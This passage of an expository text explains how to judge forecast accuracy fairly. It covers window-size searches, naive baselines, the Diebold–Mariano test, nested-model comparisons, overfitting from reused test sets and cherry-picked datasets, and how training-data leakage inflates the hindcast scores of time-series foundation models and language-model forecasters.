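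Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, address the same problem for both sliding and expanding windows, and for comparisons where neither model contains the other. They compute the test statistic for every window length from 15% to 85% of the sample, then use either the largest value or the average. In a two-sided comparison of two such models at the 5% level, the largest value must exceed 2.754, compared with 1.96 for a window chosen in advance.

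In simulations of 200 observations, trying every window size from 30 to 170 and keeping the best result gave false positives 17.5–25% of the time, depending on the test. Trying only five sizes gave false positives 13–14.5% of the time.

They also point out the opposite risk, that a researcher who tries only one window may miss a real effect. In one simulation, a predictor helped only during the first 80 of 200 periods. Standard tests detected this about 90% of the time with windows of 10 to 40 periods, but only 21–23% of the time with windows of 80, 120 or 160 periods. The test based on the largest value detected it 93.5% of the time, and the researcher didn't have to know the right window.

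Rossi and Inoue apply their tests to exchange rates, which are notoriously hard to forecast better than a no-change forecast. With a 120-month window, a model based on the difference in interest rates between countries beat the no-change forecast for two of eight countries. The largest-value test found an advantage for six of the eight, but the average test found one only for Canada. The model's advantage tended to appear with short windows, which suggests that the relationship between interest rates and exchange rates holds for a while and then changes. The six-country result is weaker support for the model than it appears, because a forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which window to use. The tests correct only for the search over windows, and Rossi and Inoue warn that searching over many countries and models can also produce false positives.

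## Judging whether one forecaster beat another

An error figure means little without a baseline. The first baseline should be a very simple forecast, such as the naive forecast for a series that behaves like a random walk or the seasonal naive forecast for one with a regular cycle. A model that does worse than this baseline is not useful for forecasting, even if it beats many other models.

### The baseline

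Papers on neural networks for forecasting often skipped this step in the early 2020s, as in Autoformer's test on daily exchange rates. The table gives the mean squared errors that Hewamalage and colleagues report at all four horizons.

| Horizon (days) | Naive forecast | Autoformer, rerun | Autoformer, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.078 | 0.149 | 0.197 |
| 192 | 0.158 | 0.299 | 0.300 |
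| 336 | 0.287 | 0.460 | 0.509 |
| 720 | 0.817 | 1.552 | 1.447 |

At 720 days, the rerun Autoformer had nearly twice the error of the naive forecast. Many later papers copied the set-up and also left out the naive baseline. One, on a network called FiLM, reported an error of 0.727 at 720 days, which would have beaten the naive forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues ran FiLM's published code in five trials, each an average of five runs, and got errors between 1.10 and 1.49. They attributed the published figure to chance, but a difference in settings seems at least as likely, because the figure is nearly four standard deviations below the average of their trials.

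The baseline also has to suit the data. The paper introducing Informer, another neural network, compared it with ARIMA on hourly data from electrical transformers, but used a version of ARIMA that can't represent daily or yearly cycles. When Hewamalage and colleagues added those cycles, ARIMA's error at 720 hours fell from 0.659 to 0.140, well below Informer's best result of 0.257.

Some later benchmarks score models relative to a baseline. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's error on each of 100 forecasting tasks by the error of the seasonal naive forecast. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of these ratios, so a model that only matches the baseline scores zero. Chronos-2, which shares some developers with the benchmark, scored 35.5% for point forecasts, and a combination of classical statistical models scored 16.4%. According to *TabPFN-3.5*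 (2026), the ranking had grown to 29 methods by September 2026 and still gave the seasonal naive forecast a score of zero.

*IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for industrial data, reports that the naive forecast's error was on average 1.217 times the seasonal version's. A model could therefore beat the naive forecast by 15% and still be slightly worse than repeating the last cycle. Classical models also need to be chosen and tuned carefully. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites the criticism that tests of large neural forecasters use poorly tuned classical models instead of the combinations that win forecasting competitions.

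*Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) found that none of its machine-learning models predicted the level of the exchange rate better than the old baseline, a no-change forecast, at any of four horizons.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Suppose a survey's inflation forecasts have a mean squared error of 1.80, and forecasts taken from bond prices have one of 1.92. The survey did better in this sample, but one of the two had to. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, uses this example to explain the test that he and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, which asks whether the gap is larger than luck would produce. For $P$ forecasts at lead time $h$, it works as follows:

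1. For each forecast, subtract the second forecaster's loss from the first's: $d_t=L(e_{1,t})-L(e_{2,t})$. A positive value means the second did better.
2. Take the average difference, $\bar d$.
3. Estimate the long-run variance, which allows for autocorrelation in the differences: $\hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$, where $\hat\gamma_j=\frac1P\sum_{t=1}^{P-j}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t+j}-\bar d)$.
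4. Calculate $DM=\sqrt P\,\bar d/\hat\sigma$. If the two forecasters are equally accurate on average, this roughly follows a standard normal distribution in a long test, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose the café's owner compares a naive forecast with a new model, both two days ahead, from 12 successive evenings. The squared-error differences, with invented figures, are

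6, 8, 2, −3, −1, 4, 7, 5, −2, 1, 3, 6

Their average is 3, in favour of the new model. The variance $\hat\gamma_0$ is 146/12 = 12.17. Two-day forecasts from successive evenings share a day of noise, so the autocovariance at a lag of one also counts, and it is 48/12 = 4. The long-run variance is 12.17 + 2 × 4 = 20.17, and

$$DM=\frac{\sqrt{12}\times3}{\sqrt{20.17}}=2.31$$

The p-value is 0.02. Ignoring the autocorrelation would have given a statistic of 2.98 and a p-value of 0.003. The differences usually have positive autocorrelation in macroeconomic data, according to *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026), so ignoring it tends to exaggerate the evidence.

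Twelve forecasts are too few for the normal approximation, however. A standard small-sample correction multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

and compares it with a t distribution with $P-1$ degrees of freedom. Here the factor is 0.874, which brings the statistic down to 2.02. The threshold is 2.20, so the new model's advantage is no longer significant.

In real comparisons too, significance can depend on the version of the test. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) compares professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US output growth with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original test gives a statistic of 2.79, well above its significance threshold of 1.96. A version that includes autocovariances at longer lags gives 2.26, and its threshold is about 2.64 because it allows for the noise in the variance estimate, so the professionals'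 advantage isn't significant under that version.

Shin and Schor recommend the second kind of test for short samples. In their simulations, with 75 forecasts at a horizon of 12 and two equally accurate forecasters, the original test wrongly found a difference 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The small-sample correction reduced this to 11%, and the version with longer lags reduced it to 5%. No version had much chance of detecting a real difference with so few forecasts. For one-step forecasts, most versions detected one 9–13% of the time with 75 forecasts and 75–81% of the time with 1,000.

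A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), two kinds of neural network did slightly worse than a naive forecast of the S&P 500 share index over 966 days, but the differences weren't significant (test statistics of 1.35 and 1.15). The paper concludes that the test lacked the power to show a difference, not that the networks matched the naive forecast.

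The test assumes that the average and autocovariances of the differences stay the same over time. Diebold argues that this is often close enough to true, because events that hurt both forecasters equally cancel out in the subtraction. The assumption fails if the new model is better before the rival shop opens and worse afterwards. Plotting the differences over time would show this.

Comparing forecasters is harder when misses are rare but matter a lot. Suppose two forecasters each give a range that should contain the next day's loss 99% of the time, and the score rewards narrow ranges but heavily penalises misses. Until a miss happens, the narrower range scores better every day. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) shows that when the test period contains few misses, the Diebold–Mariano test can favour the narrower range with high confidence, whichever forecaster is better. The number of misses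 is then a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of days.

### When one model contains the other

Suppose the café's small model uses only yesterday's sales, and a larger one adds the temperature. If temperature has no effect, its true coefficient is zero, so with the true coefficients both models make identical forecasts. Every loss difference is then zero and so is their variance, which makes the test statistic zero divided by zero.

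When the coefficients are estimated, the two models' errors differ only because of error in estimating a coefficient whose true value is zero. Clark and McCracken (2009) explain in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* that the average difference and its variance shrink at the same rate as the data grow, so the test statistic doesn't approach a normal distribution. The statistic also tends to favor the smaller model, because estimating the unneeded coefficient can only add error. The usual threshold is therefore generally too strict on the larger model.

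A common remedy is to find the threshold by simulation. The researcher fits the model with the extra coefficient set to zero, resamples its residuals to create many artificial series, and runs the whole hindcast on each. The 95th percentile of the resulting statistics is the threshold for a one-sided 5% test.

This tests whether temperature has any effect, not whether including it improves the forecasts. Suppose temperature does matter, and leaving it out raises the error variance from $\sigma^2$ to $1.005\sigma^2$. Estimating its coefficient from $n$ days adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error. With 100 days of data, the model with temperature has an expected squared error of about $1.01\sigma^2$, so it forecasts worse than the model without it. With 400 days, its error is about $1.0025\sigma^2$ and it forecasts better. The two models are about equal at 200 days.

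Clark and McCracken's own method tests whether the two models would forecast equally well on average over the test period. Its simulation sets the extra coefficients to the size that would make them do so, rather than to zero. Equal accuracy over the test period is the more relevant hypothesis for someone choosing a model to use.

### Diebold's objection

Diebold thinks that much of this literature uses his test for the wrong purpose. He and Mariano designed it to compare forecasts, including those with no known model, such as forecasts from surveys, markets or human judgement. Economists later used it to compare models by splitting the data and scoring each model's pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts. Diebold says that when the models are available, it is better to compare them on the full sample.

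One argument against comparing forecasters on held-out data is that holding data back can only lose information. For two nested linear regressions with normally distributed errors, the classical F-test on the full sample is the most powerful test available. The Bayesian comparison also uses every observation. Holding data back also gives researchers a split point to search over.

Nor does a full-sample comparison have to reward overfitting. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard measure for choosing between models, penalises each extra parameter. For a linear regression with $k$ parameters fitted to $T$ points, ranking by AIC is the same as ranking by

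$$e^{2k/T}\times\text{in-sample mean squared error}$$

In the earlier example of a regression with 10 parameters and 200 points, the in-sample error averages $0.95\sigma^2$. Multiplying it by $e^{0.1}$ gives $1.05\sigma^2$, the model's expected error on new data. This estimate requires no held-out points and is about twice as precise as the one from a 40-point test block.

The calculation depends on the relationship staying the same. Suppose a predictor reduces the error variance from $1.2\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2$ for the first 100 of 200 periods, then stops working. A full-sample regression averages the two halves and gives a coefficient half its original size. The F-statistic is around 10, which is highly significant, but using that coefficient in period 201 would raise the expected squared error by about 5%.

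In an expanding-window hindcast over the second half of the sample, the larger model's error is about 10% higher than the smaller model's. This correctly favours the smaller model, but the evidence is weak, since the Diebold–Mariano statistic would average only about 1.6 in its favour. An analyst using the full sample could also find the change with a test for structural breaks, but only if they thought to run one.

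The other main defence of hindcasts is that they reproduce real use, so their errors include the effects of late data and infrequent refitting. They can also score a random forest, a human forecaster or a chain of software, whereas AIC needs a likelihood and a count of parameters, which a random forest doesn't supply in any standard way. Diebold accepts part of this defence. He thinks hindcasts can help show how models performed in particular periods, such as recessions, provided the test uses the data as they stood at the time.

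Diebold's case is strongest when the relationship is stable and the question is which model is true or which predictor has an effect. But a true model can forecast worse than a false one, as the temperature example showed. AIC accounts for this well in regressions on stable data. For changing data or machine-learning models, the hindcast is usually the better choice, even though it is noisy.

### Reusing the test block

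These tests assume that someone chose the two forecasters before looking at the scores. In practice, people often try many models and report the best. If the models are all equally good, the one with the lowest test error ranked first by chance, and that error understates its true error.

Suppose $N$ equally good models have scores that are normally distributed around the same true error. The table shows the average distance between the best score and the true error, first in standard errors and then as a percentage for a test with 200 independent errors, where the standard error of the mean squared error is 10%. The last column shows the chance that at least one of the $N$ models passes a 5% test against an equally good baseline, if the tests are independent.

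| Models tried | Best score's luck, in standard errors | Apparent reduction in MSE, unrelated scores | Apparent reduction in MSE, scores with correlation 0.9 | Chance of a false "winner" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12% | 4% | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15% | 5% | 40% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 19% | 6% | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25% | 8% | 99% |

The fourth column is closer to most real comparisons, because models tend to miss the same points. But many papers report improvements of a few per cent, and ten tries with no real gain in skill are enough to produce an apparent improvement of that size. Roth's classification datasets showed the same effect.

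People in finance call this backtest overfitting. They often judge a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. With five years of data, the yearly Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about 0.45. The best of 100 unrelated worthless strategies would therefore have a ratio of about 1.1, which many investors would consider good.

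$N$ includes every setting anyone tried, as well as the models reported in the paper. It also grows when a whole field shares one test block. In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) describe how long-horizon forecasting research has settled on fixed datasets and horizons, and warn that winning on them may become the aim. Even a researcher who runs the test once may be using a design that earlier researchers selected with the same data.

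The simplest remedy, as in the supermarket example, is to choose a model on a validation block and score only that model on the test block. If that is no longer possible, researchers should at least report how many models and settings they tried, so that readers can adjust. The crudest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so at the 5% level, one of 20 models would need a p-value below 0.25%. This is too strict when the models are similar. Diebold points to two alternatives that use resampling and allow for the similarity. White's reality check tests whether the best of many models really beats a benchmark, and the model confidence set identifies a group of models that should include the best one.

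Writing down the test plan in advance also helps. *Foundation or Formula?* froze its protocol before making any forecasts and recorded every departure from it.

Testing on new datasets is the most convincing remedy, but its benefit is temporary. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, assembled 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, and made 98 forecasting tasks from them. According to *Toto 2.0* (2026), the benchmark deliberately avoids familiar datasets such as ETTh1, one of the transformer series. But now that the benchmark is public, developers can tune on it as they did on the old ones. Shchur and colleagues describe two stronger designs. An organiser can keep the test data secret and limit the number of submissions, but researchers then get less detail about where their model failed. Alternatively, an organiser can collect forecasts before the outcomes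 exist, but researchers then have to wait months for a score.

### Choosing the datasets

The choice of datasets can also make a comparison misleading. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 forecasting models on a collection of standard datasets and ranked them on smaller selections. When four datasets were chosen separately to favor each model, six of the 13 could rank first and ten could rank in the top three. With three datasets, seven could rank first.

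These figures show what a researcher could achieve by choosing datasets to favor a model, not how often an honest choice gives the wrong result. There are more than 700 ways to choose four datasets from a collection of this size, and the study needed only one that made the model look good. Roque and colleagues also estimate that testing on six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

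A single dataset can decide a comparison even without cherry-picking. In *Position*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) tuned five leading neural networks on 14 datasets. One of them, iTransformer, had an average squared error of 0.57, compared with 0.71 for the next best. Almost all of the gap came from one set of brain recordings, where iTransformer's error was 1.69 and the next best model's was 3.65. Without that dataset, iTransformer and three of the others averaged between 0.48 and 0.51.

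The averaging method caused much of the problem. Squared errors on the brain recordings were several times larger than on the other datasets, so they dominated the total. With the geometric mean of ratios that fev-bench uses, the brain recordings would have given iTransformer an advantage of only about 5% over the closest competing model.

The choice of forecast horizons can also change which model ranks first. When Brigato and colleagues dropped one of the four standard horizons at a time on six of the datasets, three different models came first, depending on which horizon was missing. They also note that iTransformer's original paper reported wins in 33% of its comparisons, or 71% after averaging over horizons and treating four similar electricity-transformer datasets as one. An updated version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and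 colleagues, 2026), extends the tests to eight models, and small changes in the set-up again altered the conclusions.

Leaving out difficult datasets has the same effect. *FinTSBridge* (2025) notes that researchers often drop the exchange-rate dataset, one of eight in standard use, or replace it with data on influenza-like illness, because exchange rates have no clear cycle and are hard to predict. This removes the dataset on which the naive forecast beat Autoformer.

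A benchmark can measure how much its ranking depends on the choice of tasks. Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks at random from their 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate how often one model beats another. They do this 1,000 times and report the range that covers 95% of the results. In their 2025 comparison of forecasts that include uncertainty, Chronos-2 stayed clearly ahead, but second place could have gone to either TiRex or TimesFM-2.5.

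Hewamalage and colleagues warn that with a very large number of series, even tiny differences between models become statistically significant. A chain with thousands of stores could find that one model is more accurate than another by a statistically significant 0.1%, and still be better off with the less accurate model if it is cheaper.

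## Forecasters that have already seen the test period

The tests described so far assume that whoever splits the series also trains the model, but many forecasters are now already trained. A time-series foundation model, such as Chronos, TimesFM or Moirai, is a neural network trained once on a large collection of series from many fields. Anyone can then use it on a new series without further fitting, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also give probabilities for future events, and their training text covers much of the public web.

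If the supermarket's manager downloads one of these models and cuts the sales data at 31 December 2024, the model may still have learned from 2025 data, including series that rose and fell with the supermarket's sales.

### The date that counts

A hindcast with a pretrained model avoids leakage only if every test target is later than all the data that influenced the model or its forecasts. These include the pretraining set, anything the developers later used to tune the model or choose between versions, and any documents the model can look up while forecasting.

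Suppose a model has the history below, with invented dates. For each date, the last column gives the number of the manager's 338 test windows for 2025 that have all 28 targets after that date.

| Date | Event | Windows entirely after it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | Pretraining data end (the published cut-off) | 157 |
| 30 September 2025 | Tuning data end | 65 |
| 17 November 2025 | Release | 17 |

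A manager who relied on the published cut-off would use 157 windows, but 92 of them would have targets from the months the tuning data covered. The release date is the safest choice, because a model fixed on 17 November can't have been trained on later data. But it leaves only 17 windows, and they all include 4 to 15 December, so together they are little better than a single test. A full year of targets after the release would run until 17 November 2026.

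Comparing models makes the wait longer. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) argue that the test has to start after the latest training date of any model compared. If a second model came out on 2 March 2026, the manager would have to score both on sales from 3 March onwards.

### Overlap between training collections and benchmarks

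Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 time-series foundation models published up to January 2026. Of the 401 datasets they found, only 6% had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. A dataset of Australian electricity demand was used to pretrain Lag-Llama and Timer and to test Chronos and TimesFM on zero-shot forecasting. Lag-Llama's pretraining data also included ETTh1, an electrical transformer series that many papers use as a test.

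Comparing dataset names can miss an overlap between training and test data. One set of electricity records is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. Another dataset is a subset of an Australian dataset, with its values divided by 1,000. Chronos was trained on solar power data from every US state at five-minute and hourly intervals. The GIFT-Eval benchmark includes the Alabama part of that data, partly at other intervals. Two later models, TiRex and Toto, were trained without the solar data as a precaution.

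Benchmark builders have tried to deal with this by supplying training data. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) pairs 23 test datasets with a separate pretraining collection of about 230 billion values that excludes them. This works for models trained on that collection, but developers can use other data.

A more reliable check compares the values, as Talagala's program did for the M competitions. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared 300 stretches of US rainfall records with the files Chronos trained on, after converting tenths of a millimetre to hundredths of an inch, and found exact matches for 299. This method can confirm that a series is in the training data, but ruling it out would require searching all of the data, including rescaled and resampled copies. For the gauges they believed absent,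 Yang and colleagues relied on the list of datasets.

Training on related series can also leak the test period, as seems to have happened in M4, so keeping the supermarket's sales private doesn't protect the test. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, which tested forecasts of the metro's passenger numbers without using them in training. The mean absolute error was 439 when the bus, road and train series used for training stopped at the start of the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued through it. Nearly every training series was closely related to the metro, so this is probably close to the worst case for this kind of leak.

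Meyer and colleagues then made the related data a small part of the training set. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, of which seven were stock indices (the US Dow Jones and six from other countries), and tested it on the S&P 500 in 2020. One version had stock data up to December 2019 and the other up to December 2020, which included the COVID-19 crash. Up to 1 May, the version with the later data had an average error of 190 points, compared with 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of ten training runs. After that, the two performed equally well. The ten runs differ only in their random starting points, so they show that the effect is real for this crash but give little indication of how large it would be for other events.

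### How much overlap changes the score

To measure the effect of direct overlap, Aksu and colleagues retrained Moirai on their clean collection and compared it with the original version, which had trained on some of the benchmark's datasets. The clearest results are for Seattle road traffic, recorded every five minutes. The table gives each version's mean absolute percentage error divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast.

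| Moirai size | Version | Short horizon | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Overlapping | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| | Clean | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Base | Overlapping | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| | Clean | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Large | Overlapping | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| | Clean | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The overlap more than halved the large model's error at the medium horizon. Results on other datasets are less consistent. On one daily traffic dataset, the overlapping base model did worse than the clean one, at 0.78 against 0.55. The published results for two hourly traffic datasets are identical except for a shift of one horizon, which looks like a copying error. Meyer and colleagues report average benefits of 8, 15 and 29 percentage points for short, medium and long horizons. These averages are probably too high because they include both hourly datasets and leave out the daily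 data.

The two versions also trained on different collections, so the overlap isn't the only difference between them. If the original Moirai had seen only the earlier part of each series, some of its gain is what any model would get from being fitted to that series. That's still unfair to the models it competes with, but the supermarket's manager could get the same benefit legitimately by fine-tuning.

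Yang and colleagues looked for an effect using two neighbouring groups of US rain gauges, only one of which was in Chronos's training data. They had four sizes of Chronos forecast the last 64 days of 576-day stretches from 2010–2014 for both groups. They scored the forecasts by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives the true values more probability.

All four models did about 3–4% worse on the gauges they had trained on. Five models from other families, whose published training lists don't include these gauges, also did worse on them, so these gauges seem to be harder to forecast. After adjusting for this, Yang and colleagues estimate that the largest advantage from training on a gauge consistent with their data is about 5%, or just under 6% if they treat nearby gauges as one unit. The study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more, so these tighter limits depend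 partly on the observed difference being in the opposite direction.

To test how much repetition matters, the researchers planted copies of rainfall records in a new training set and continued training six models on it. Training on an exact copy about 20 times gave a mid-sized Chronos a detectable advantage. The largest Chronos and a TimesFM model needed 8 to 10 repetitions, and the small Moirai showed no effect after 320. The researchers estimate that Chronos's pretraining included each day of the real rainfall records about once, and almost never included an unbroken 576-day stretch. TimesFM also gained from near-copies and from blends with other series, so indirect contamination is a bigger concern for that family.

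The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The small Moirai model in GIFT-Eval gained little from the overlap on the Seattle data too, and Yang and colleagues couldn't test the large Moirai because its training was unstable. Daily rain is also mostly noise, while traffic has regular patterns that a model can learn. Benchmark scores for traffic or electricity deserve more suspicion than scores for rain, at least until someone repeats the gauge study on traffic and electricity data.

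### Asking a language model about past events

Researchers can test a language model on past events by asking it, for example, for the probability as of January 2023 that an event will happen by the end of 2024. The usual measure is the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

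The model may have read about the outcome in training, and it doesn't need to remember it perfectly to benefit. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model partial recall as a pull of the honest forecast $p_0$ towards the outcome:

$$p=(1-w)\,p_0+w\,y$$

If leakage moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from its leak-free value $p_0$ to the outcome $y$, the remaining error is $(1-w)(p_0-y)$, so the Brier score is $(1-w)^2$ times the leak-free score. With $w=0.5$, the score falls by 75%. For example, a leak-free forecast of 30% for an event that happened scores 0.49, while a forecast moved halfway to the outcome, to 65%, scores about 0.12.

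One popular remedy is to instruct the model to ignore information from the test period. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these, 201 had resolved before any of the models' knowledge cut-offs and 276 after all of them. The prompt told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. If this had worked, they should have done about equally well on both groups, apart from any difference in difficulty. The instruction closed 48% of the performance gap between the groups. It worked best on business questions, closing 91% of the gap, and worst on politics, closing 33%, perhaps because elections get so much coverage.

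Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem either. Models trained to reason at length before answering kept to the date in 98.8% of their written reasoning, slightly more than the other models, but their remaining gap was larger (0.097, against 0.067 for the other models when asked to reason step by step).

The two groups of questions might differ in difficulty, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, which resolved in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cut-off around the end of that quarter, scored 0.136 (lower is better), and GPT-5.1, with a cut-off in September, scored 0.204. On questions after both cut-offs, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. DeepSeek may have recalled the outcomes or had more recent background knowledge. Either would invalidate a test that claims to forecast from January 2023.

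A model can infer the answers to some test questions without recalling the events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model tested in 2025 can infer from the date that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. The paper reports that this kind of flaw affected at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another. The fix is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

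### Knowledge cut-offs and search results

A model may contain information from after its published knowledge cut-off. Developers publish the date to tell users when the model's information becomes unreliable, and it may cover only the pretraining text, while the feedback used for tuning comes from later months. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 by asking when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It answered that there was no record of a meeting. When the prompt stated that the model's cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date of 15 November. They note that the visit was already under discussion in October, so the answer may have been a good guess.

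The instructions that a company adds to its chatbot can also contain facts from after the training cut-off. One version of Claude had a cut-off in November 2024, but its instructions reportedly mentioned the US presidential inauguration of January 2025. Paleka and colleagues therefore treat the release date as the upper limit on what the model itself could know, and a buffer of a few months after the stated cut-off as a weaker alternative.

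Forecasting systems often search the web as well, and testers usually restrict the search to pages dated before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this restriction on 393 Metaculus questions. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google and, for 389 of the questions, from DuckDuckGo. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

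| Share of questions with at least one page that… | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| contained major later information | 71% | 81% |
| revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Later information came mostly from pages that had changed since publication. A 2017 page on North Korean missiles listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article had a box of related stories that included a launch in December 2023. Some pages had wrong dates. A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 gave a clue by not mentioning a war. The problem was worse for older questions, since the pages had had longer to change. About 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with about 27% for 2025.

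To measure the effect of leaked pages on scores, El Lahib and colleagues had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025, after its training cut-off. The model's Brier score was 0.242 when it was given pages free of later information, about the same as with no search at all. Its score was 0.108 when the pages stated the answer or strongly hinted at it. They chose these questions because each had at least one page that gave the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

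Filtering out pages that reveal later events doesn't remove all hindsight from search results, because the search engine's ranking also reflects those events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became widely known only with the pandemic. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved, dated copies of web pages instead. These copies exclude later edits, but some hindsight remains if a present-day search engine ranks them.

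### Comparing scores before and after the cut-off

A common check for contamination is to see whether a model does better on questions that resolved before its cut-off than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check isn't enough on its own. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cut-offs, and compared the earlier half with the later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, with Brier-score gaps of up to 0.061, although none of the answers could have been in their training data. Training data is more informative about the months just after the cut-off than about later ones, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

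The reason is easy to write down. For questions before the cut-off, the tester sees only

$$\text{measured loss}=\text{honest loss}-\text{leakage}$$

and any honest loss at or above the measured one fits the data equally well. More questions don't help. The tester needs some information from outside the hindcast, and Zhang and Stadie suggest two sources. One is the cut-off date itself: background knowledge should fade gradually around it, while memorised answers should stop abruptly, so a sudden jump in the error there is a sign of leakage. The other is a similar model that is known to be clean over the same questions, whose own change in score shows how much is due to fading knowledge.

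They checked the methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that the news-style articles for one copy stated how 988 forecasting questions had turned out. That copy's Brier scores improved by about 0.01 on questions with one such article and by 0.063 on those with 64. It showed a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cut-off, compared with 0.012 for the other copy. The jump overstated the true average gain per question, which was 0.024, partly because most of the planted answers were "no" and the model had learned to lean that way on later questions too. The jump is therefore better evidence that a leak exists than of how large it is.

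Zhang and Stadie found one clear case of leakage in real models. GPT-5.5's advantage over live forecasts made by older models in its family dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cut-off (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). They found no significant leakage in the other leading models they tested, but their tests could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.05 to 0.11 or larger, and would have missed a leak equivalent to one article per question.

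Rainfall data have the same problem. Yang and colleagues found that Chronos did better on rainfall from after mid-2024, which it can't have seen, than on older records from the same gauges. The difference was about twice the effect they were trying to measure, and simple rainfall statistics were enough to distinguish the two periods.

### Remedies and their costs

*Testing on data from after the cut-off* is the easiest remedy, but it leaves little to test on. The manager, for example, has only 17 windows. Li and colleagues point out that the most capable models tend to have the latest cut-offs, so the fewest usable questions are left for testing them.

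Training models in date order allows a long test on data they have not seen. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues trained a series of language models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each only on text available at a given date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) applies the same limit to the tuning data of a later version, so the model whose training data stops in 1999 leaves more than two decades for testing. *NoLBERT* (2025) uses only text from 1976 to 1995 and checks the model on text from 1996. Developers of learned weather models do something similar when they train a separate version for each test year.

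The drawback is that every date needs its own model. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that this takes heavy curation as well as retraining. The models are also small. *DatedGPT* (2026), which offers yearly cut-offs, compares its models with others of around one to four billion parameters. A good hindcast from such a model is weak evidence of how well a much larger one would forecast.

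It can still show whether hindsight matters for a particular task. He and colleagues predicted next-day stock returns from financial news and got a Sharpe ratio from ChronoBERT comparable to that of leading models trained without a date limit. They conclude that hindsight bias was modest in this case, but stress that its size depends on the model and the application. Next-day returns are a mild test, because few texts discuss how one stock moved on one day. A model that reads central-bank statements from 2021 is more exposed because, as *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) points out, it may have read plenty of later commentary on the inflation that followed.

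*Live benchmarks* collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, so no training data or search result can contain them. *TS-Arena* (2025) requires developers to submit forecasts of 186 energy series in advance, and has run more than 5,000 rounds. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) also takes its test values from after the models' cut-offs. For language models, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions with no known answers, and compares the models with expert forecasters and the public on 200 of them.

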